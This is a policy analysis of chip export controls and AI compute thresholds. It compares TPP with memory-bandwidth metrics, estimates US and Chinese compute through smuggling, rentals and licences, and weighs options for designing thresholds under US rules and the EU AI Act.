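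The weakest part of the argument is that nobody has the method. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. Critics add that much of the brain's training happened in advance, through evolution. Byrnes's side can answer that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, too little to store what an adult knows. But the genome could still contain a very good starting design that would be hard to find.

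Memory is another reason to doubt the gaming-PC estimate. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. The estimate therefore depends on software storing the same abilities in about a four-thousandth of the space. That may be possible, since much of the brain controls the body or duplicates information, but it is a large assumption.

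A third objection is that chips would still matter even if the efficient method worked. A company with 100,000 H100s could run a huge number of copies, or use the same method to train something far more capable. Finding the method might also take many large experiments, which chip limits would slow down. These points are persuasive for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but less so for one that wants to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, because a single published discovery would be enough to make that possible.

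In that case, no chip threshold could separate risky machines from ordinary ones. The gap that Goodman and his co-authors described would have closed, since the computers needed for dangerous work would be no faster than those already in millions of homes. A limit below 1,600 TPP would cover a large share of gaming PCs and do nothing about those already sold. Slower chips with enough memory could still do the same training by running longer.

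### Limits on research

MIRI's draft international agreement would cap training and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. But each improvement in training methods lets a smaller cluster do the same work. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could do the 10^23 FLOP of brain-like training in about six months without being monitored. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training on consumer or widely scattered hardware.

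Governments would find research much harder to inspect than data centres. A large cluster needs a building and a power supply, but a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers. It would also be hard to decide what to restrict. If the efficient method came from studying the brain, a ban would have to cover some neuroscience. A better training method may be useful for medicine as well as weapons, and some of the work that makes models more efficient also helps researchers understand and control them. Many scientists would see the restrictions as censorship. Any country that cheated could gain a large lead.

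In 2000, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) listed a similar option for supercomputers, which was to control software instead of machines. Most of the officials and industry representatives it interviewed thought this would add little, because sensitive programs were already protected by secrecy rules or by their owners, and nobody could restrict the rest. Some of the software for building clusters was free on the internet, and universities routinely shared their work.

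Supporters of research limits can reasonably reply that limits wouldn't need to stop every researcher to slow progress, since most would obey the law and funders would avoid banned projects. Much of the best AI research already takes place in a few companies that keep their methods secret, and the United States has restricted nuclear weapons research by law since 1946. But the less computation AI needs, the more the limits' success depends on the few who would not obey. For supercomputers, GAO recommended that the Defense Department also determine what countermeasures it needed against the military uses that export controls could no longer prevent.

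## Do imperfect chip thresholds still restrict AI developers?

TPP misranks chips for much of today's AI work, but a limit based on it may still leave Chinese companies with far less computing power than they would otherwise have. Whether it does depends on how easily they can replace the chips they can't buy.

### Why a poor measure can still work

Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and energy efficiency all depend on advanced manufacturing. A country without the factories to make fast processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore falls behind on all three, whichever one a rule restricts.

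Huawei is in roughly this position. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, to get no further than 5-nanometre-class transistors before 2030, because American rules block sales of the machines that print smaller ones. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's current B300. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's 384-chip system.

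This argument supports controls on factory equipment better than it supports TPP. Nvidia has access to the best factories, so it can cut one feature of a chip and keep the others, as it did with the H20. Even without such redesigns, the features improve at different rates. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.4 years. At those rates, speed increases 127-fold over a decade and bandwidth roughly eightfold.

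A second argument is that developers want more chips of every kind because reinforcement learning and long reasoning need fast arithmetic for some steps and fast memory for others. A company that is short of chips has to choose between training a new model and serving the one it has. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to chips.

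American cloud companies complain of shortages too, so complaints alone don't show that the controls work. Prices are better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, restricted chips may resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few buyers would pay that if they could get an equally good chip legally.

### Estimates of the gap

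The Institute for Progress, which favours tight controls, made its estimate while the US government was considering whether to allow sales of the B30A to China. The B30A is a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. The institute assumed that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China would go to customers in the United States.

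With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times as many as China. If smugglers took 4 per cent of American production, China's total would rise to about 443,000, and the American gain would be between 11 and 12 times China's. If Nvidia sold B30As to China in the same proportion as it sold chips there before 2022, the ratio would be about 4, or less if factories couldn't make extra chips. In the most extreme scenario, China would gain slightly more computing power than the United States.

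The B30A would have a TPP of more than 28,000, so officials would refuse it by default under the January 2026 policy. But that policy made H200 exports possible. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that it could permit exports of up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by early November, though the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales that Nvidia disclosed that month suggests the number could be higher.

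Both studies by the Institute for Progress appear to compare chips by arithmetic speed. The first counts five Huawei Ascend 910Cs as one B300, but two and a half would match a B300's memory bandwidth. If all the Chinese chips were 910Cs and all the American ones B300s, comparing them by bandwidth instead would cut the 31-fold gap to about 15-fold. The second estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China uses memory that could have gone into 75,000 B200s for other customers. It concludes that the lost B200s would together have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. Their combined memory bandwidth would be only 1.25 times as high.

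Del Sozzo and colleagues compared single chips instead of national totals. They divided the TPP of the B300, the best chip available in the United States, by that of the best chip Nvidia could export to China. The ratio was 23.6 when that chip was the H20 and fell to 3.54 when the government allowed exports of the H200. Like TPP, these ratios don't account for memory size or bandwidth, and they don't measure how many chips China gets.

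Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. It converts them to H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share is less than 4 per cent. Only Epoch AI also reports some results by memory bandwidth. For the other studies, the table adds bandwidth ratios calculated from the chips' specifications and Epoch AI's production estimates.

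| Comparison | By arithmetic speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| One B300 and one H20 | 23.6 times | 2 times |
| One B300 and one H200 | 3.54 times | 1.7 times |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | about 25 times | about 18 times |
| The same, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | about 200 times | 71 times |
| The same, in 2028 | about 100 times | 32 times |

Single chips look very different under the two measures, but Huawei's total output is small under both. The last two rows exaggerate Huawei's weakness because they leave out chips with slower kinds of memory. Huawei plans to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026 with memory that probably comes from China. Including those chips would reduce the gap in arithmetic from 200-fold to about 46-fold.

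The choice of measure matters more for chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China imported before April 2025 had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. That corresponds to nearly 1.5 million H20s, which together have the memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, and most of those chips have roughly the H100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth. By these estimates, smugglers supplied three times as much arithmetic speed as the H20 imports but less than half as much memory bandwidth.

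National totals also depend on whether they include rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

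ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two broader estimates of the computing power Chinese companies use. Adding up legal, smuggled and domestic chips and Western cloud services gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services need gave 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, as its analyst admits, so the close match may be luck.

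Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares all the computing power in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It projects a sixfold American advantage in 2027. Strictly enforcing against smuggling and remote access and ending H200 licences would raise that to twelvefold. By 2030, the advantage under this policy could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

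### What strong Chinese models show

Despite this shortage, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. As of December 2026, they trail the strongest public American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI expects a longer lag in chips, with Huawei's staying three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

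Chinese developers can be closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, because many developers still train on Nvidia hardware. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) offers technical evidence. A developer starts training from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves traces in the trained model's parameters. Unemployment Labs searched for the chip layouts that could reproduce those traces. The method gave the right answer in all 24 cases where a developer had named its hardware.

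Traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. These chips need a licence for China, and nobody has reported one. The traces show which chip created a model's starting numbers, and the six models were probably trained on Blackwell chips too. They don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H100 and H200.

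Unemployment Labs estimates that each of the Blackwell models needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. American frontier clusters can have more than 100,000. Even a severe national shortage might therefore leave enough chips to train a few strong models. But the estimates cover only final training runs, which account for a minority of developers' research spending. A popular model also needs many more chips to serve its users.

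*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument against judging controls by national chip totals. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, without adjusting for quality. With that many chips, China could still gather 100,000 for one developer and match the largest American training runs of the time. CSIS thinks this strategy will stop working if a single frontier model comes to require millions of chips.

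More efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, also help developers with few chips. But American companies can copy these methods and run them on more chips, so efficiency lets Chinese developers reach a given level of ability sooner without necessarily closing the gap with their American competitors.

Training on domestic chips provides some direct evidence against the controls' effectiveness. The Chinese company Meituan reports that it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

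Price comparisons also depend on the performance measure. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. For generating text, Huawei's main problem may be how few chips it can make.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the gap will last. They cite Britain's failure to keep textile machinery from spreading to rival industries in the nineteenth century, and argue that restrictions encourage the target to develop alternatives. China's slow chip production makes this less of a concern for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects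 that Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028.

### Four causes of apparent failure

When a Chinese company releases a strong model, the chip measure is at fault only if the company had good chips because the export rule measured the wrong feature. The company may instead have had them because the rule came too late, because someone smuggled the chips or rented them out abroad, or because the government chose to allow the sale. Critics often blame the export controls in general, without separating these causes.

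| Case | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, sold until late 2023 | About 790,000 chips | Wrong feature |
| H20, sold until April 2025 | Nearly 1.5 million chips | Wrong feature |
| HBM bought before the controls of December 2024 took effect | 13 million stacks | Late rule |
| Processor wafers that Huawei obtained from TSMC through another company | About $500 million | Diversion |
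| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion (alleged) | Diversion |
| Megaspeed's data centres in Southeast Asia | At least $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment | Rental abroad, possibly diversion |
| H200, sold under licence in 2026 | About 40,000 chips by early November | Policy |

The H800 is the clearest case of a rule based on the wrong feature, because the 2022 rule allowed sales of a chip with all of the H100's 16-bit speed. The H20 is harder to classify, because it is an example only if the controls were meant to restrict inference as well as pre-training. The H20 sales that continued after reasoning models appeared in late 2024 also happened because the rule was updated too late, and those approved in August 2025 were a policy choice.

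Diversion is the hardest cause to measure. Epoch AI combined two methods to reach its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One added up publicly alleged smuggling, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of known sellers in China by their likely sales. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

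Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues put the value of suspicious shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. These records don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but Nanos and colleagues note that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traced restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities.

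Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before November 2026. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres in late 2025, about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. These chips make up more than a third of the publicly alleged cases in Epoch AI's study, so the study's total also depends on whether they were smuggled. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

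Megaspeed's supplier benefited from a gap in a trade blacklist, and no change to TPP would have stopped its sales. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but left out its American affiliate, Aivres. Aivres could therefore keep buying from Nvidia, and sold $4.6 billion of equipment to a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean report on a Financial Times investigation.

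The six Blackwell models are cases of diversion or rental, though the traces aren't enough to determine which. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency began mapping legal rentals abroad after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Financing documents cited by Grunewald suggest that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this. Whether the chips were diverted or rented, the thresholds had correctly identified Blackwell as a chip to restrict.

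No study isolates how much the choice of measure has affected Chinese AI. Such a study would have to estimate what Chinese developers could have built under a different threshold, with the same smuggling, rentals and licences. Most available estimates can't be used for this because they convert every chip into a single number based on arithmetic speed. China gained enough memory bandwidth from the H20 that the effect on inference could be large.

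## How can a compute threshold be designed to last?

A chip designer has limited silicon area, power and money to divide among arithmetic units, memory and links. If a rule caps one of these components, the designer can devote more resources to the others. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) calculated how much a company could gain this way and how a government could write a rule that reduces that gain.

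### What a better metric can do

Ning and Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton University, started from the features that American chip rules had limited by then: TPP, performance density and the bandwidth of a chip's links. They identified the parts of a chip's architecture that these limits constrain, then searched through possible designs that comply. This search requires predicting the speed of chips that nobody has built. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that the same research group had already published for predicting how fast such chips would run language models.

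The optimised designs improved prefill by 4 per cent and decode by 27 per cent compared with a restricted chip. A company could therefore obey the rules and still sell a chip that ran language models faster than one that needed a licence. Decode gained more because the rules at the time limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different metrics predict a chip's speed. Designs with the same TPP vary widely in how fast they run a given model. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT, for example, have the same TPP but generate 23 and 57 tokens per second. Adding limits on other parts of the architecture rules out the more extreme designs, which narrows the spread of speeds. With the best combination of metrics, the spread was 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical computing speed alone. A narrow spread helps a regulator predict what a permitted chip can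 do, though the regulator still has to decide how much performance to allow.

These results cover inference only, so they don't show whether the same combinations would predict speed in pre-training or reinforcement learning. The study came out in June 2025, before BIS set its limit on memory bandwidth, and it used the AI methods of that time. A metric that predicts decode speed closely today could become less accurate after a change like DeepSeek's compressed attention, which made decoding depend much more on arithmetic.

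### Ways to make a rule last

A government can improve the metric, update it, or rely on something other than chip features.

| Design | Change it can survive | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several chip metrics joined by "and" | Few, because a chip must be strong in every listed feature | Makers can avoid it by weakening one feature |
| Several chip metrics joined by "or" | A shift in demand from one listed feature to another | Covers many harmless products |
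| Measured speed on reference workloads | New kinds of chip | Needs testing, and goes out of date with the workloads |
| Limit relative to the best current chip | General growth in chip speed | Rises even if the danger stays the same |
| Scheduled review with power to amend | Any change that officials notice in time | Officials may not act, and companies can't plan |
| Cap on total quantity | Buyers making up for weaker chips with more of them | Needs records of every sale, and misses smuggled chips |
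| Rules on use or customer | Any change in hardware | Hard to check after the sale |
| Trigger based on tested capability | Any change in training method | Works only once a model exists |
| Duties on large developers as companies | Computation moving between stages of development | Misses small developers |

### Three invented chips

An invented example shows how a change in AI methods affects the first three designs. Suppose a government wants to restrict any chip at least as useful as a reference chip with a TPP of 8,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second. Three products are on the market.

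| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9,600 | 3.6 |
| Compute-heavy | 16,000 | 1.5 |
| Memory-heavy | 3,200 | 6.0 |

Developers use them for training, which depends only on TPP in this example, and for decode, which depends only on bandwidth. At first, their typical mix of work would keep the reference chip busy with training for 90 per cent of its time and with decode for 10 per cent. Then AI methods change, and the mix becomes 10 per cent training and 90 per cent decode. The time another chip needs for the same work, as a multiple of the reference chip's time, is:

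time = training share × (8,000 ÷ TPP) + decode share × (3 ÷ bandwidth)

Before the change, the compute-heavy chip takes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 times as long as the reference chip, so it is 1.54 times as fast.

The "and" rule restricts chips that reach both 8,000 TPP and 3 terabytes per second, and the "or" rule restricts chips that reach either. The benchmark rule restricts chips that match the reference chip's speed on a fixed mix of work.

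| | Balanced | Compute-heavy | Memory-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before the change | 1.20 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| Speed after the change | 1.20 | 0.54 | 1.43 |
| "And" rule | Restricted | Free | Free |
| "Or" rule | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Benchmark rule, original mix | Restricted | Restricted | Free |
| Benchmark rule, updated mix | Restricted | Free | Restricted |

Before the change, the benchmark rule classifies all three chips correctly. The "and" rule misses the compute-heavy chip, much as the American rule of 2022 missed the H800, and the "or" rule needlessly restricts the memory-heavy chip. After the change, the "and" rule misses the memory-heavy chip, and the "or" rule needlessly restricts the compute-heavy one. Unless officials update the mix, the benchmark rule now misclassifies two of the three chips and gives the same results as a limit on TPP alone.

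The memory-heavy chip resembles an actual proposal, the Reasoning Processing Unit, which Adiletta and colleagues designed for models that write long answers. They allocate power and chip area to memory bandwidth first, and use a lower-capacity type of high-bandwidth memory to save energy and money. In simulations, the design's throughput was up to 18.6 times that of an H100 system.

Because the benchmark rule tests each chip alone, it also misses the gains from combining different chips, which the table doesn't show. After the change, ten memory-heavy chips do the work of 14.3 reference chips. If a buyer replaces one of them with a compute-heavy chip and gives it all the training, the ten do the work of 20. The compute-heavy chip adds as much as seven reference chips would, but the updated benchmark leaves it unrestricted because it scores only 0.54. This assumes that the buyer can completely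 separate the two kinds of work, but developers already do much of this when they use different chips for prefill and decode. The "or" rule would have stopped the purchase of both kinds of chip.

### Measuring real speed

A benchmark measures software as well as hardware. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of peak arithmetic speed that developers use at 35 to 50 per cent for well-optimised work and as little as 10 to 20 per cent otherwise. A new chip with poor software could therefore score below a benchmark limit, then become several times faster after export once its owners improved the code. A manufacturer that wanted a low score would have a reason to delay those improvements. TPP avoids this problem because it is based on theoretical peak speed, which software can't raise.

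A regulator could reduce the risk by testing each chip with the best software available and retesting it later, but retesting would not bring back chips already delivered to buyers. It might be safer to keep TPP and bandwidth as the legal limits and use benchmarks to check whether they still rank chips correctly. Exporters would then know before a sale whether they need a licence, and officials would find out when the limits have stopped working.

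The LessWrong article argues against any single measure for all AI hardware. For example, a measure of HBM bandwidth would give the Groq LPU a score of zero. The article suggests tracking each type of chip separately, by its own bottlenecks. A commenter prefers a universal measure based on how much uncertainty about the result each operation removes, in bits per second, which could also cover analog and brain-inspired chips. Separate tracking would work well for monitoring, but a law that used it would have to define each type of chip, and companies could then design products that fall between the definitions. The universal measure avoids that problem, but the amount of uncertainty removed depends on the data a chip processes, so a rule would have to use the chip's theoretical maximum. Reliance on a theoretical maximum is also the main weakness of TPP.

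### The burden on harmless products

The "or" rule is the most durable of the three in the example, but real markets contain many more harmless chips than the example does. Every added metric covers more products that score high on it for other reasons, such as network switches with fast links and gaming cards with fast arithmetic. Their makers must then apply for licences or prove that they qualify for an exemption.

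It can be hard even to tell whether a product is covered. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, the review that found 13 Intel CPUs apparently above an American limit, could not calculate performance density for some chips because the makers hadn't published the die area. The makers know this figure, but a small reseller may not. The review recommended that companies and third-party sellers get legal advice.

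Ning and Wentzlaff suggest reducing this burden with an "architecture-first" approach, in which the rule defines harmless products by their physical design. American rules now classify a gaming card by how its maker markets it. An architectural definition could instead describe a card that draws images well but is inherently slow at AI. It could limit matrix units, for example, since games rely on them less than AI does. Makers would know what to build, and buyers couldn't get a good AI chip just by ignoring how the card was marketed.

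The current limits also encourage odd designs. Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), calls the limits counterintuitive for chip architects, who normally try to minimise die area because it largely determines manufacturing cost. A density limit instead rewards larger dies, such as the H20's, which is partly disabled.

An architectural exemption could still go out of date. If researchers found a way to run AI well on the parts of a gaming card that the rule leaves unrestricted, millions of exempt cards would become useful for AI. Officials would have to review the exemption along with the limits.

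### Limits that move with the frontier

A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a limit set at half the arithmetic speed of the best chip at the time would be only a tenth of the best chip's speed a little over three years later. For memory bandwidth, the same change would take nearly eight years. A relative limit avoids this because it is set as a percentage of the best available chip's performance.

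President Trump suggested something like this in August 2025 when, according to IFP, he said he might allow China a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes a "sliding scale" based on performance as one of three options in the debate over the H20 and H200. The other two are banning all such chips and keeping the existing thresholds. Supporters hope a sliding scale would protect the most advanced technology while keeping American companies in the Chinese market.

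But officials who set a limit as a percentage still have to choose a metric. The H200 has about 29 per cent of the B300's TPP and 60 per cent of its memory bandwidth. If officials set the limit at 50 per cent of the B300's TPP, the H200 is well below it. If they set it at 50 per cent of the B300's bandwidth, the H200 is above the limit and the H20 is exactly at it.

A relative limit on single chips also doesn't control how many chips a customer buys. If a chip has half the performance at half the price, two of them cost the same as the original and do nearly as much work, though they need extra electricity and communication.

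The purpose of the rule determines whether a moving limit makes sense. A government that wants to keep a rival a certain distance behind needs a limit that moves with its own best chips. If the rule is meant to address a specific danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, the limit shouldn't rise just because Nvidia has released a faster chip, and better algorithms may even be a reason to lower it.

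### Quantities and customers

The January 2026 rule combines chip limits with customer checks and a cap on quantity, set at half of the American shipments of the same chip model. BIS counts in TPP, but because the cap is a share of the same model's shipments, counting memory bandwidth or chips would allow the same number of H200s. This makes the cap unusually resistant to changes in AI methods. However, it rises with American demand, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on China's computing power.

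The customer checks also don't depend on chip features. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), licence holders must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The paper adds that the policy immediately raised questions about whether anyone could enforce it.

Ansari similarly argues that export controls in general depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either. That is a serious weakness when a chip fits in a suitcase and a customer can hide behind a shell company.

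Cloud companies can check more easily, because the chips stay in their buildings. But their checks work best for training, where a few large customers rent many chips for weeks, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often from other programs. In his September 2026 paper, Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. He found none adequate against a state that has advanced technical skills and runs the models itself. Customer rules for inference are therefore more useful against ordinary misuse than against the governments that export controls target.

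### Testing models and regulating companies

A trigger based on capability applies regardless of how a developer reached that capability. The EU's AI Act already has one, since the European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek-R1.

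Testing can also correct a threshold that covers too much. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported both a new threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already contains a limited rebuttal mechanism. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and a developer whose model the Commission has designated can later ask for a reassessment. Easier rebuttal would reduce the harm from a badly set threshold, but it would do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission would still have to designate.

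Capability tests can't replace export limits on chips, because an exporter has to decide whether to sell chips before anyone has trained a model on them. But the tests can supply evidence for changing the limits. If tests show that developers with permitted chips are producing models with dangerous abilities, officials know that the limits are too loose or that companies are getting around them.

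Rules could also place duties on companies rather than on individual models. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors suggest this partly because it avoids disputes over which computation counts towards a model. In the earlier teacher-student example, the released model stayed just under the European threshold, although the whole project used six times that much computation. A threshold for all the computation a company uses in research and development would easily cover that company, even if it moved work from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

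California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to verify but a poor measure of danger. A start-up can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it has many customers, while a large company may train only one modest model. Spending on research compute would be a better measure, but most private developers don't publish it, so a regulator would need the power to demand it.

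Some researchers want to combine several factors. Ansari cites Watson's proposal for a framework that weights compute and other sources of capability separately. Such weights are hard to choose and keep current. American officials faced this problem in 2006, when they gave vector processors three times the weight of other processors. A list of separate triggers, any of which leads to closer examination, would be easier to explain and correct.

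### Who can change the number?

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that it can adopt by itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The law sets no deadline and, as Ansari notes, no formula for adjusting the threshold.

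Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons to change the threshold, but the two can support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which supports lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which supports raising it. The article's reference to the state of the art suggests a relative limit, which would also favour raising the threshold. The Commission probably could not replace training compute with a different measure without new legislation, because the legal presumption refers specifically to computation used for training.

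The Commission does not appear to have used this power. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update, and that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission preferred to handle the update separately from its wider simplification of digital rules. When legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 as part of that simplification, they did not change the threshold, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, mentions no other amendment.

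The delay matters more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of developers whose models count as systemic risks. The Commission is at least collecting evidence that could support a change. Its AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

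Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The reviews matter more than the size of the increase because, by Ansari's figure, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in 20 months. To stay as close to the frontier as it was in December 2023, the threshold would have had to reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. DeepSeek-R1's training compute is less than one per cent of that. If the threshold is raised, regulators therefore need a working power to designate models below it.

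California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions in the state's law every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, so the process has yet to produce an amendment. The fixed date makes the review harder to postpone than in the EU, though legislators can ignore the recommendations.

BIS has the most freedom of the three. It can change American export limits without a vote in Congress and put a new rule into effect before hearing from the public. It has used this power often, while the Commission has not used its similar power over its own threshold. Officials' willingness to act on a review clause seems to matter more than the clause's wording.

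### Adapting without surprising everyone

Frequent changes to a compute threshold make it harder for companies to plan. Designing a chip takes years, and a data centre needs customers for long enough to repay its loans. If the threshold can change at any time, companies may avoid lawful projects near it. Bertuzzi describes the European threshold as an early test of how well rules can combine adaptability with legal predictability.

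A predictable limit is also easier to avoid. Nvidia could design the H20 to fit the rules so closely because BIS had published exact numbers, and Chinese companies bought millions of HBM stacks after American officials signalled that controls were coming. A formula that raises or lowers the limit automatically would let chipmakers and Chinese buyers plan years ahead.

To make reviews predictable, governments could publish the date of each one, the evidence they will use and how long existing contracts remain valid, but keep new export limits confidential until they take effect. Asia Society reports proposals for a standing technical advisory process and regular updates, which would fit this approach. Announcing a training-compute threshold in advance does less harm, because developers can't stockpile future models, though some might rush a release to avoid new requirements.

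BIS should probably change its metrics less often than the limits it sets on them. Companies can adjust to a new TPP limit fairly quickly, but a new metric requires new tests, definitions and legal advice. If the rule always limited arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips, BIS could respond to most changes in AI methods by tightening one limit and relaxing another.

### Signs that a threshold needs revision

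The share of AI work that goes to training rather than inference is the most useful figure to watch, because it determines which chips matter. In the invented example, the compute-heavy chip becomes less useful than the reference chip once training falls below two-thirds of the work, and the memory-heavy chip becomes more useful once training falls below a quarter. A regulator could calculate these crossover points for real chips and schedule a review as developers approach them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many hours customers use each type of chip, but developers would have to report how they divide those hours between training and inference.

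A gap between a chip's score and its measured speed is another clear warning, especially when a permitted chip outperforms a restricted one at a common task. By that standard, the H20 should have prompted a review as soon as Nvidia announced it, because it could generate text for a single user faster than the restricted H100. Regulators can look for such gaps before a product exists by running proposed designs through the kind of simulation that Ning and Wentzlaff used.

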